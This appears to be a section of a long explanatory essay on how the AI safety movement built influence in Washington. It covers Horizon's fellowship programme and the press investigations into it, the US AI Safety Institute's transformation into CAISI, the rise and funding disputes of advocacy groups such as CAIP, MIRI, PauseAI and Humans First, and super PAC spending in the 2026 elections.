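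Horizon's fellowship has grown steadily. According to a January 2026 recruitment notice, Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), the organization had placed more than 80 fellows full-time since 2022 and planned to train and place another 35 that year, its largest class so far. Horizon considered its staff numbers the biggest obstacle to further growth, which suggests that it had no trouble finding applicants or offices to host them.

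### From application to office

Horizon takes applications a full year before the job starts. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) advertises the 2027 class, for which applications closed on 30 August 2026. Applicants answer written questions, provide references, attend interviews and do a short paid work test. They need to know their technical subject, though they may have learned it through "deep self-study", and they don't need policy experience. Each applies for a placement in Congress, the executive branch or a think tank. Horizon planned to make most of its offers by the end of November.

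Horizon's training runs for ten weeks, from January to March. It is remote and part-time, so fellows can keep their jobs or finish their degrees. They learn how the federal government works and how to write memos for busy readers, and they hear from people who have worked in policy for years. At the end, they spend a weekend in Washington meeting dozens of specialists. Ten weeks of part-time study is too short to master a subject like the federal budget, and the introductions may well be more useful than the lessons.

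Matching follows in April and May. Fellows choose which offices to approach. Horizon introduces them, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews, and each office decides whether to take them. Most fellows get several offers and nearly all find a place. That is good evidence of demand, although offices don't have to pay for the fellows' work.

Fellows usually start in the summer. Horizon pays their salaries, and the host office supervises their work. Junior fellows, who mostly have less than three years' experience, serve six months. Everyone else serves a year, with the chance of a second. A fellow can spend the first year at a think tank and the second in Congress, or the reverse. Junior fellows in the 2027 class may go only to think tanks, but an earlier fellow, Charlie Mlcek, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee after graduating in 2025. He described himself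 in Washington and Lee University's *W&L Outcomes* as the first person to win the congressional fellowship straight out of college.

Pay for the 2027 class starts at $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and $190,000 for a new senior level, which typically requires at least 12 years' experience. Everyone also gets $17,000 in place of benefits. In 2023 most fellows had a base salary of $105,000. Zwetsloot defended this modest figure by saying that he wanted people who would stay in public service afterwards, and that a programme that paid too much would attract people who would not accept a government salary.

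Horizon has since moved some way from that principle. In July 2026 it recruited for a second programme, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which sends people with relevant experience to executive-branch offices to work on AI security as soon as possible. Fellows are paid $170,000 to more than $200,000, and senior fellows start at $250,000 (Ogar, 2026, *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*). The main federal pay scale ends just below $200,000, so a senior fellow who wanted to stay on would probably have to take a large pay cut. But the programme is meant to fill a gap quickly, and people who can do that have other well-paid options.

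Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time jobs in policy and government, including at the State Department and the Department of War. The figure includes jobs at think tanks and advocacy groups, so it is unclear how many alumni became officials. The programme was always meant to start careers, and the figure fits that purpose. A fellow who does well for a year gains references and a network, and their office often wants to keep them on.

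### The legal basis

Federal law generally forbids outsiders to pay an executive-branch employee for doing government work, so a fellowship needs a specific legal route. The best known is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, under which Ben Buchanan went from Georgetown to the White House. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *IPA Agency and Candidate Guidebook* (2024), the program began as an exchange of talent between federal and state or local government. The specialist does the agency's work under its direction and returns to their employer when the assignment ends. The agency and the employer negotiate who pays, and a nonprofit employer may pay the whole salary.

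The Federation of American Scientists' *Flexible Hiring Options for Federal Managers* (2023) describes a second route, called Schedule A(r). The agency hires a fellow as a temporary federal employee from a pool that a fellowship programme has already selected, without the usual open competition. This is quicker than ordinary federal hiring.

The two chambers of Congress govern outside fellows through their own ethics codes. News reports about Horizon usually cite the 1970 act for congressional fellows too, but that act is mainly about federal agencies. The Senate requires anyone who works full-time in one of its offices for more than 90 days a year, and who is not on a government payroll, to agree in writing to follow its code of conduct. Under House guidance, offices should not give fellows duties that benefit the sponsor, beyond broadening the fellow's own knowledge. That rule is much harder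 to apply to a foundation that wants governments to take a certain kind of risk seriously than to a company with a contract at stake, because almost any competent work on AI could count as a benefit to the foundation.

### Why offices want them

A House member's small staff has to cover everything from farm subsidies to war. Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, found that no House member seemed to employ anyone to work only on AI in October 2026, nearly four years after ChatGPT's release. Committee staff write the technical briefings, which each member's personal staff interpret and adapt to the member's priorities.

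This arrangement leaves large gaps. A member who isn't on the relevant committees gets little help. The majority party also hires most committee staff, so much of the expertise can change when control of the chamber does. Irwin pointed out in October that if Republicans lost the House in the November elections, as expected, Democrats would choose most of the committee staff for the next Congress.

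Moran, a Texas Republican in the House, is recruiting a fellow to work only on AI in his personal office from January 2027, in addition to the legislative aide who already handles the subject. He told Irwin that in every other office AI is "one of multiple things that that staffer has to handle". He may want the extra help because he introduced a bill in June that would make frontier AI companies report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, but he sits on none of the committees that matter most for AI legislation. His China committee has technology staff, but it cannot send a bill to the floor.

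Outside fellows have filled part of the gap, but they are not included in that count because members do not employ them. TechCongress, a nonprofit that places technologists only in Congress, is on its 16th class. Its *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows for 2026. Eight went to Democratic members or committee staff, six to Republican ones, and one to the House Appropriations Committee. Nine have AI among their subjects. One covers AI and the energy supply for Representative Julie Fedorchak, another covers AI and national security for Senator Eric Schmitt, and a third covers AI regulation, data centres, automation and privacy for Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The other six work on subjects such as consumer protection, energy and the running of Congress.

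TechCongress supplies general technical competence, and any contribution it makes to AI safety is a by-product, while Horizon concentrates on AI and biotechnology. The difference may hardly matter to a chief of staff. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, had a Horizon fellow in 2023 and has a TechCongress fellow in 2026.

Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellowships are too small to meet the need and that government "really needs this capacity in-house, permanently". A supply of free experts may also make it easier for Congress to put off paying for its own, a possibility he did not raise. Moran's decision is slight evidence against it.

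### Fellowships for people at an earlier stage

Most people new to AI policy are not ready to work in a congressional office, and several programmes prepare them. GovAI, which began as a group of academics at Yale and Oxford, is now an American charity with a British subsidiary. It runs fellowships in Washington twice a year. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* offered three months of research on a topic of the fellow's choice, with an expert supervisor. The programme stresses "bipartisan engagement" and how the American political system shapes AI governance, a marked change from the academic seminars of 2018. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) presents 16 fellows from that summer, and GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* has the same format.

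The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has a similar programme. Its 2026 fellows worked from 1 June to 21 August, in Washington or remotely, but all had to spend the first two weeks in the city, according to Opportunities for Africans. They ranged from undergraduates to senior experts. Opportunities for Youth's *Fully Funded AI Policy Fellowship 2025* (2026) describes full-time work on independent projects with a mentor.

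GovAI and IAPS fellows finish with a piece of research and some acquaintances in the field, but without having worked for a government. Horizon and TechCongress fellows spend months answering a politician's questions or drafting for an agency. Research fellowships are a fairly low-cost way to find out whether someone is good at policy, but a congressional office will usually care more about a government placement.

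Horizon also helps people who never become its fellows through its Career Accelerator, a part-time, remote, nine-month program it started in 2025. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) promises each participant a mentor, with some mentors coming from among Horizon's fellows and alumni. By January 2026, the first two groups had brought in more than 60 people, and Horizon had committed about $400,000 in career-change grants of up to $100,000 per person. It planned to take 100 to 150 or more people a year and increase the grants to more than $1 million annually. At that size, the accelerator would reach several times as many people as the fellowship. Because participants would enter policy through ordinary job applications, it would be much harder for outsiders to trace who had helped them.

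### The investigations of 2023 and 2025

In October 2023, as the Senate was deciding how to regulate AI, Politico published an investigation of Horizon's fellows. It reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen people in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and each had a fellow who worked on AI or a related subject. A fourth fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was promoting a plan to license AI developers. Politico also found current or former fellows at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee.

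The facts Politico reported have held up. It also argued that the fellows belonged to a network that was pushing Washington to focus on the long-term dangers of AI. The network's critics feared this would distract Congress from rules that would bind technology companies now. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had advised the Biden White House, told Politico that people should ask what the catastrophic claims were based on. He also thought that limits on who may build risky AI would favour the leading companies.

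Later accounts went further, with Lazzaro (2023) writing in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". "Covertly" is hard to defend, because Open Philanthropy had published the name, background and host office of every fellow in the first class, including Max Katz, a physicist in Heinrich's office who had worked for the chipmaker Nvidia. Horizon also named its fellows on its website. Still, a voter who called Heinrich's office would have had no particular reason to suspect that a foundation was paying the person who handled AI, which is a fair complaint about outside fellowships in general.

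Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that the foundation "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows", the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. Zwetsloot said he had run the project independently from the start. He also said Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from any donor who seems to want a particular policy outcome from the fellowship. On fellows from AI companies, he said some former employees are quite critical of what they saw there.

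There is no good reason to doubt any of this, but it answers only part of the criticism. A funder can shape a programme without speaking to the fellows, by choosing which subjects it covers. Open Philanthropy's work on global catastrophic risks focused mainly on AI and biosecurity, and its grant for the first class of fellows cites both. A foundation worried about hospital prices would have paid for experts on that subject, and Congress would have heard more about it.

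Fellows still had a good deal of freedom within these subjects. In the first class, Michael Yang, who had studied algorithmic fairness, went to the Center for Democracy and Technology to work on equity in government technology, a present-day problem of the kind critics thought the network ignored. Katarina Watney joined an office at the Department of Health and Human Services that was responsible for the COVID response. Three of the 15 fellows had previously worked at institutes devoted to existential risk or similar long-term dangers. That share is far higher than among Washington staff in general, though far lower than it would have been if the programme had set out to place believers.

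The Washington Examiner returned to the story in 2025, this time focusing on export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China. It found two fellows whose profiles on Horizon's website mentioned the controls. One had worked on "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The other, a data scientist, had worked at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, studying how they might reduce risks from AI and biology combined. Both received offers to stay in government.

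The Washington Examiner's most suggestive case was Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. While his office was hosting a Horizon fellow, it wrote letters with Elizabeth Warren's office about Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. The Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill and got no answer. A fellow with technical training may well have worked on it, since offices want fellows for such work. But Banks had long taken a hard line on China, and nothing in the Examiner's report shows that he would have acted differently without the fellow.

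Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest and said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". This conflates the industry with Open Philanthropy, as Ted Cruz had done in 2024, though the foundation's own links to AI companies are a real question. The description also fits this example badly, because chip companies had good reason to dislike the bill. Two years earlier, critics cited by Politico had feared that Horizon's fellows would distract Congress from regulating technology companies, but now the complaint was that they might have helped to regulate one. Both complaints could be true of different fellows, but that would mean the fellows did not all want the same policies.

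Horizon told the newspaper that its fellows "span the ideological spectrum" and that their host offices decide what they work on. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which is consistent with Horizon's account. An unnamed person close to Horizon, who knew fellows socially, said they disagreed about export controls and about effective altruism itself. Anonymous social impressions are weak evidence. Some fellows have also published essays attacking the apocalyptic arguments about AI and opposing heavy regulation of it, which is stronger evidence that their views vary.

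Neither investigation established that a fellow had changed a law's text against the wishes of the elected member, and a newspaper could hardly have established that from outside. The member can ignore a fellow or send them away. The most worrying influence is milder and more common. When a busy senator asks the one person in the office who understands AI which problems matter, the answer depends partly on what that person read before coming to Washington.

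### The US AI Safety Institute

Fellows mostly enter government below the level at which it makes decisions. Paul Christiano, one of the best-known researchers in AI safety, entered much closer to the top. In April 2024 Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, made him head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, which the administration had set up a few months earlier inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute's job was to test advanced models and work out how others should test them, but it had no power to regulate. Christiano was to design and run tests for dangers to national security.

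Paul Christiano had led a team at OpenAI that worked on making language models behave as people intend, and helped develop the now standard method of training them on human judgements of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team tested GPT-4 before its release. Few people had more relevant experience. But he also had long ties to effective altruism, and in 2023 he had said on a podcast that he saw a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover that killed many or most humans.

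In March 2024, before Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced Paul Christiano's appointment to the US AI Safety Institute, VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over it. They feared that his association with effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. The report relied on anonymous sources, so it is hard to judge how many people felt this way. Their worry was understandable, because NIST depends on its reputation for neutral measurement. Still, when the institute tests whether a model can help someone build a weapon, other laboratories can check the result, whatever the tester believes about AI risk.

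The institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that August for access to new models before and after their release. It lost its political protection in January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, left the next month. Soon afterwards, news outlets reported plans to dismiss about 500 people at NIST, mainly probationary employees, who are recent hires with little legal protection. The institute had many of them because it was little more than a year old.

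In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He presented the change as a break with regulation justified by safety, and made the centre the industry's main point of contact in government for voluntary testing. Much of the technical work continued. CAISI still examines models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and it now pays more attention to foreign systems. In September 2025, after evaluating models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, it reported that they were less capable than leading American models and easier to hijack with malicious instructions. In early 2026 it began an initiative on standards for AI agents.

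## Why did lobbying groups form beside the research institutes, and what do they disagree about?

None of the institutions the field built before 2023 was meant to lobby Congress for particular laws. CSET supplied analysis, and Horizon supplied staff. The lack of lobbying hardly mattered while few members of Congress had any opinion about advanced AI.

In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, followed with a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who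 had done much of the research behind modern AI. That month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models.

Jason Green-Lowe, who later ran one of the new lobbying groups, thinks the field wasted that spring. He says Congress panicked, but the people who had worried about AI for years "had neither a concrete policy to offer nor a political advocacy network". By 2023 the community had people in Washington but no bill for them to propose. Carrick Flynn had warned in 2017 that it might get only one narrow window of opportunity, but he had also advised it not to propose laws too early.

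### The new groups and what they may do

A group that wants to lobby freely has to organise as a 501(c)(4) instead of a 501(c)(3), which means donors cannot deduct what they give. Under the tax rules for 2026, someone with an income of $5 million saves about $341,000 in federal tax by giving $1 million to a 501(c)(3) research institute, but nothing by giving it to a lobbying group. Most companies with matching schemes won't match donations to a 501(c)(4), and private foundations that fund one take on extra paperwork. So research would probably attract more money than lobbying even if every donor thought the two equally useful.

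Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is the most conventional of the new groups. Eric Gastfriend helped start it in 2023 and told Matsakis that he was paying for it himself. He ran a telehealth company with his father and had earlier co-founded an effective-altruist group at Harvard. Open Philanthropy gave ARI $3 million in 2024. ARI wants congressional offices to consult it on anything to do with AI, so it works on present harms as well as catastrophic ones. By 2025 it had the largest team of any such group in Washington.

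The Center for AI Safety kept its research in a 501(c)(3) and lobbies through a separate Action Fund. The fund focuses on national security, above all stopping advanced chips from reaching China. It spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, about a tenth of what OpenAI spent. Encode, which began as a youth group called Encode Justice, covers a wider set of risks and works on legislation from the annual defence bill to state law. The Secure AI Project works almost entirely in state legislatures. Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official who complained in 2024 about effective altruists stumbling into Washington, leads lobbying for the AI Policy Network and talks to Congress about superintelligence.

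Of these groups, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) sought the strictest regulation. Four volunteers with no political experience launched it in June 2023. They soon hired Green-Lowe, a former product-safety litigator who had been an effective altruist for 15 years. He became CAIP's director and wrote a model bill that would make developers of the most advanced systems submit to private audits, and would let a small federal office block a release if it found the audit inadequate. CAIP's lobbyists tried to meet for half an hour every quarter with most of the House and Senate staff who handled AI. They also ran briefings on subjects staff already cared about, such as AI and music, and in February 2025 they brought teams from 14 universities to Capitol Hill to demonstrate the dangers of AI.

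By its own count, CAIP held 406 congressional meetings in under two years with at most ten staff. Green-Lowe reported that three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills. None of those bills passed, and he would not name the offices, so outsiders can't judge how much the edits mattered. His stories about how little staffers knew are more informative. In December 2024 at least five offices, some of them on the Judiciary Committee, were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. The following April the head of a district office asked him for something explaining what a data centre is.

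### Green-Lowe's argument with the funders

In May 2025 CAIP had about $150,000 left and was spending $133,000 a month. A year earlier, donors had written six-figure cheques after half-hour Zoom calls. By then, Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and several others had turned it down, and Green-Lowe said none of them had given him a specific criticism. He appealed for donations on the Effective Altruism Forum, then expanded the appeal into seven posts, which he summarised in *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025). He argued that the field's funders had their priorities backwards.

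Using public websites and LinkedIn, he counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers on AI governance in the United States and 55.75 full-time advocates, a ratio of about 3.6 to 1. He thought the advocates should outnumber the researchers, because governance research does good only if somebody brings it to people with power. He compared this to building houses, where a surveyor is worth having alongside a thousand builders, but if only two people are on the site, both should be hammering. A paper that lists the pros and cons of a policy is several steps from a law. Somebody must turn it into a proposal, draft a bill and persuade politicians to support it, and with so few advocates he expected the process to stall partway through.

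Green-Lowe's count is rough. He sorted people mostly by job title and did not publish the list, because some organisations on it preferred not to advertise their interest in catastrophic risk. He also left out CAIP's own ten employees, and adding them lowers the ratio of researchers to advocates to about 3.1 to 1. Many think-tank researchers also brief officials, as CSET's did from the start. To allow for this, Green-Lowe assumed that every researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and was half as good at it as a professional, and he still got a ratio of nearly 3 to 1.

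So the imbalance is probably real. Whether it is a mistake depends on whether the field already has plans worth carrying out, which Flynn had doubted. Green-Lowe addressed this question in *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025). He noted that Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy had seen no consensus in 2021 on how to respond to AI, and by 2023 tentatively favoured some policies. Green-Lowe thought it was too late to be tentative. At a minimum, he wanted companies to have to check with somebody else, such as an insurer, an auditor or a regulator, before releasing a model that cost a billion dollars. He said anyone who still thought such a rule might be bad should name a downside that could outweigh the benefit.

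His argument seems right for a modest rule of that kind. It is less convincing for CAIP's own model bill, which could go wrong in many more ways because it included emergency powers and a federal office that could stop a product launch.

#### What the commenters said

Some readers questioned whether CAIP deserved the money, even if advocacy in general did. One warned of adverse selection, arguing that when every major funder has passed on a group, small donors should suspect that the funders know of a problem, especially as funders have little reason to criticise a grantee in public. Green-Lowe answered that he would have accepted a concrete complaint, such as that he had offended people or that his proposals were unrealistic, but funders had only told him their decision, without specific reasons.

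Others looked for the reason in the funders' circumstances. A government-relations professional thought that coverage like Politico's 2023 investigation had made federal policy work riskier for prominent donors. Another commenter suspected that donors who had invested in AI companies, or whose friends had, would be reluctant to fund anyone trying to slow those companies down. The commenter was not confident of this, and noted as a counterexample that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had helped to fund CAIP.

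The appeal raised some money, including $10,000 from one reader, but far too little to keep CAIP open, and it closed in 2025. A former employee later blamed the high standard that funders set for advocacy, but conceded that CAIP had hired too fast, put people in the wrong jobs and lost two of its founding team to disagreements about direction. When asked whether the work had made a difference, he said nobody really knew. He estimated that direct advocacy received less than 3% of AI safety spending, though he thought the true figure might be anywhere from 1% to 15%.

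CAIP's failure is weaker evidence of a prejudice against advocacy than Green-Lowe claimed. Open Philanthropy had given ARI its $3 million only nine months before his appeal, so it was willing to fund some lobbying. Both groups courted Democrats and Republicans, but ARI covered many issues, while CAIP openly put catastrophic risk first. Funding seems to have depended at least as much on the style of advocacy as on whether a group did advocacy at all.

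### The case for caution

That difference of style is the main dispute among the field's advocates. Some prefer an inside approach, seeking influence through expertise, relationships and government posts. Others want public pressure from campaigns, protests, constituents and elections.

The inside approach rests on access, which a group can lose by asking for too much. Green-Lowe himself reported that when CAIP raised the idea of a ban or pause on superintelligence with congressional staff, the usual response was "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". He guessed that putting a unilateral American moratorium on the agenda would take protests on the scale of those against the Vietnam War. Attention is scarce, too. If the average staffer has 20 or 30 minutes a year to think about AI, as he estimated, a clumsy advocate may use up the time a better one needed. (The effect could also run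 the other way, since a staffer who has heard of the subject is likelier to take the second meeting.)

A bad law is a more serious worry, because Congress seldom repeals laws. CAIP answered that drafters could include an expiry date or require Congress to renew the law. That meets the objection fairly well in principle, but an industry that has adapted to a weak law may lobby to keep it.

Advocates also disagree about partisanship. In the discussion under *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, one commenter argued that a backlash had already happened. The commenter said that the Biden administration had adopted some of advocates' technical proposals in its 2023 executive order, and that this alone had turned Republicans, who had been fairly neutral, against the subject. Green-Lowe doubted that the hostility would last. He said the Republican staffers he met in 2025 did not oppose reducing catastrophic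 risks and were waiting to hear the White House's view. But he agreed that the order had been careless. His rule was to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties, and he thought that bypassing Congress had made the stronger measures that would have had to follow less likely.

This backlash followed from the kind of expert, low-profile work that the inside approach recommends, although people often cite the backlash as a reason to keep quiet. The experts had persuaded one party's administration without first winning over anyone in the other party. A public campaign with support from both parties might have protected the policy better.

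Green-Lowe's other complaint about discretion was that several groups concerned mainly with catastrophic AI risk present themselves as ordinary national security think tanks. He argued that if politicians believe this description, they have no particular reason to call the group in an AI emergency, and if they see through it, they have a reason not to trust the group. He underrates how well a group can do when politicians believe the description. CSET did well under a general description of this kind, which fitted most of its staff.

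### MIRI, PauseAI and ControlAI

Some of the people who lobbied government most vocally had previously kept furthest from it. In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. The institute wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood it far better. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) said the institute had become more pessimistic about solving the alignment problem in time and more hopeful, "relatively speaking", about governments, mainly because ChatGPT had led policymakers to discuss extinction seriously. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) gave the objective as "Shut it Down".

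Most commenters applauded, but one predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would only discourage people from technical research. Another asked how confident anyone could be that a research institute would make a difference in policy. MIRI kept its 501(c)(3) status, which limits what it can do in Washington, as a member of its communications team explained.

In 2010 Yudkowsky and his co-authors set aside a restrictive global treaty, partly because it would be hard to enforce. Fifteen years later, the institute's staff tried to design an enforceable one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the scale of AI training and outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement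 impossible to verify. People could still use today's safe applications. Because the two countries do not trust each other, much of the plan concerns how each could check the other's compliance. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

This is close to what Yudkowsky in 2008 called a unanimous strategy, which fails if even one party defects. His institute, MIRI, adopted it because it had lost faith in the alternative. Much of the disagreement over tactics comes from different expectations about whether other measures can prevent disaster. Someone who thinks that every other path ends in extinction can reasonably spend a career on a treaty with a small chance of success. People who expect audits and liability law to prevent most of the harm will think that career wasted, and may fear that talk of a shutdown makes audits harder to win.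 MIRI does not reject smaller measures, and in November 2025 its Technical Governance Team welcomed a Senate bill on evaluating AI risks as "an exciting step".

By 2026 the institute was running something like a political campaign. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) lists an opinion article that called on the US government to lead a global halt. The article ran in The Hill, a newspaper that many congressional staff read. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, by then the institute's president, hosted Senator Bernie Sanders at its offices in February, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. In March Soares spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco.

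PauseAI and ControlAI both began in 2023 with similar aims. PauseAI is a volunteer movement. Holly Elmore founded its American branch, which wants a treaty banning superintelligence until somebody can show how to keep it safe. The branch has more than 15 local groups that hold public meetings, write to elected officials and visit them. ControlAI relies more on professional staff. It has briefed more than 250 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany, and works with popular video makers to reach the public.

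Protests have been small so far. The March demonstration drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, with signs that Transformer found rather esoteric. On 10 April someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous couple of years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. One man's alleged crime is poor evidence about a movement, but advocates who depend on access to officials had long dreaded being associated with violence. The Center for AI Safety had already parted with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying that people should respond to the AI race by burning down the laboratories. He said he regretted the words.

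### The search for ordinary members

Sherman, a video producer from Baltimore who knew nothing about AI until he read an article by Yudkowsky in 2023, still argues that the field has to recruit people like him. He would start with whatever already bothers them, such as a data centre near the school or a child's chatbot, and raise extinction later. Alexander McCoy, an organiser on the left, told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money unless it allies itself with constituencies that have power of their own. He said Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and the organised groups that take part will shape the result.

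Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks this would throw away the field's two best assets, the credibility of its experts and the vague goodwill of most voters. The demands that draw large protests, such as a moratorium on data centres, are often poor policy, and a movement that takes up everyone's grievances may drop its original one. In a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation, existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. This supports the case for seeking allies, but it also suggests that those allies will want something else.

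Some recruiting of outside allies is under way. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a gathering in Berkeley where people who normally make videos about romance novels or climate change got advice on explaining rogue AI. They had come through the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week course for online creators. In March 2026 the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute is a co-founder of the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which includes more than 50 organisations. Signing a declaration commits a union to very little, so it is too early to say whether such allies would use their own money or votes to address the risk of extinction.

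#### Humans First

The boldest attempt was aimed at Donald Trump's supporters. In a 2025 Pew survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, but Republican politicians had to reckon with a White House that wanted light regulation. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run the Center for AI Safety, discussed a new group in 2025 with Joe Allen, a writer who had worked on Steve Bannon's programme War Room. Zhang and a colleague incorporated the group, which became Humans First, in January 2026. McCoy led its left wing and Amy Kremer led its right wing. Kremer, a Tea Party veteran, had helped organise the rally that preceded the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021.

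Humans First went public in March. While about 75 New Yorkers of all persuasions were meeting in a church hall, David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, shared *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an essay in The Dossier by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel. Schachtel called Humans First astroturf, a fake grassroots movement with hidden sponsors. He argued that effective altruists had no standing with conservatives and had built a group that did not look like theirs. Sacks's post drew more than 21 million views, and Elon Musk called the essay "troubling".

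*MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reports that Jeremy Ornstein, one of the organisers, told NBC News the Center for AI Safety had incubated the group and lent it its first funds. The Center replied to Schachtel that the less influence effective altruism had on AI safety, the better. Allen denied that anyone had "head-hunted and stooged" him.

In April, Humans First became a purely conservative organisation with Kremer as chair. She told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that the left and right operate too differently to share a group. In Transformer's view, the accusations also played a large part. Allen, who had wanted a nonpartisan movement, left.

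Kremer says that she doesn't know Dustin Moskovitz, that he had not given to the Center for several years, and that Humans First was already separate when she joined. Open Philanthropy had given the Center more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024. By the summer of 2026 Humans First had still not repaid its loan from the Center, and Kremer would not disclose the amount. Schachtel was therefore right about where the group came from, but wrong to conclude that the feeling behind it was fake. Transformer, which Coefficient Giving funds, reported that more than 30 people stood in pouring rain and wildfire smoke at a rally against a data centre in New Jersey in July 2026. They included Democrats, Republicans and people fed up with both parties, and most knew little about Humans First beyond its name. Local residents had organised themselves, and the national group had joined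 them.

Kremer can reach people no think tank could. In an April article for The Washington Times, Kremer (2026) told Trump's followers that change "almost always starts with the people" and asked them to push for safeguards on AI. In May, more than 60 allies of the president, including Kremer and Bannon, urged him to have the most powerful models tested and approved before release, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The same request from effective altruists would have had no effect on that White House.

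She also answers to her own supporters. In October the group published an "America First AI Policy", which calls for export controls and visa restrictions. *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026) first reported it. The Center for AI Safety's Action Fund also favours export controls. The visa restrictions have no similar precedent in AI safety policy; CSET's researchers had spent their first years in Washington working out how the United States could attract more AI talent from abroad.

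## What did the field do in the 2026 elections?

While Kremer courted Republican voters at rallies, others in the field courted politicians of both parties by paying for advertising in the 2026 midterm elections. Nobody in AI safety had spent this much on elections since Sam Bankman-Fried backed Carrick Flynn in 2022, and this time they faced opposition from industry.

Their opponent was Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million (Gage, 2026, *The AI factions*). By April 2026 the network claimed more than $140 million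 (Axios, 2026, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*).

### How Public First is built

The safety side responded in November 2025. Its main organisation is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, which works alongside three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and Public First works with both. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, leads the Democratic group, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, leads the Republican one, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Leading the Future is also divided by party, with Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Both sides presumably use separate groups because few Republican primary voters would respond well to an advertisement from a group that also helps elect Democrats.

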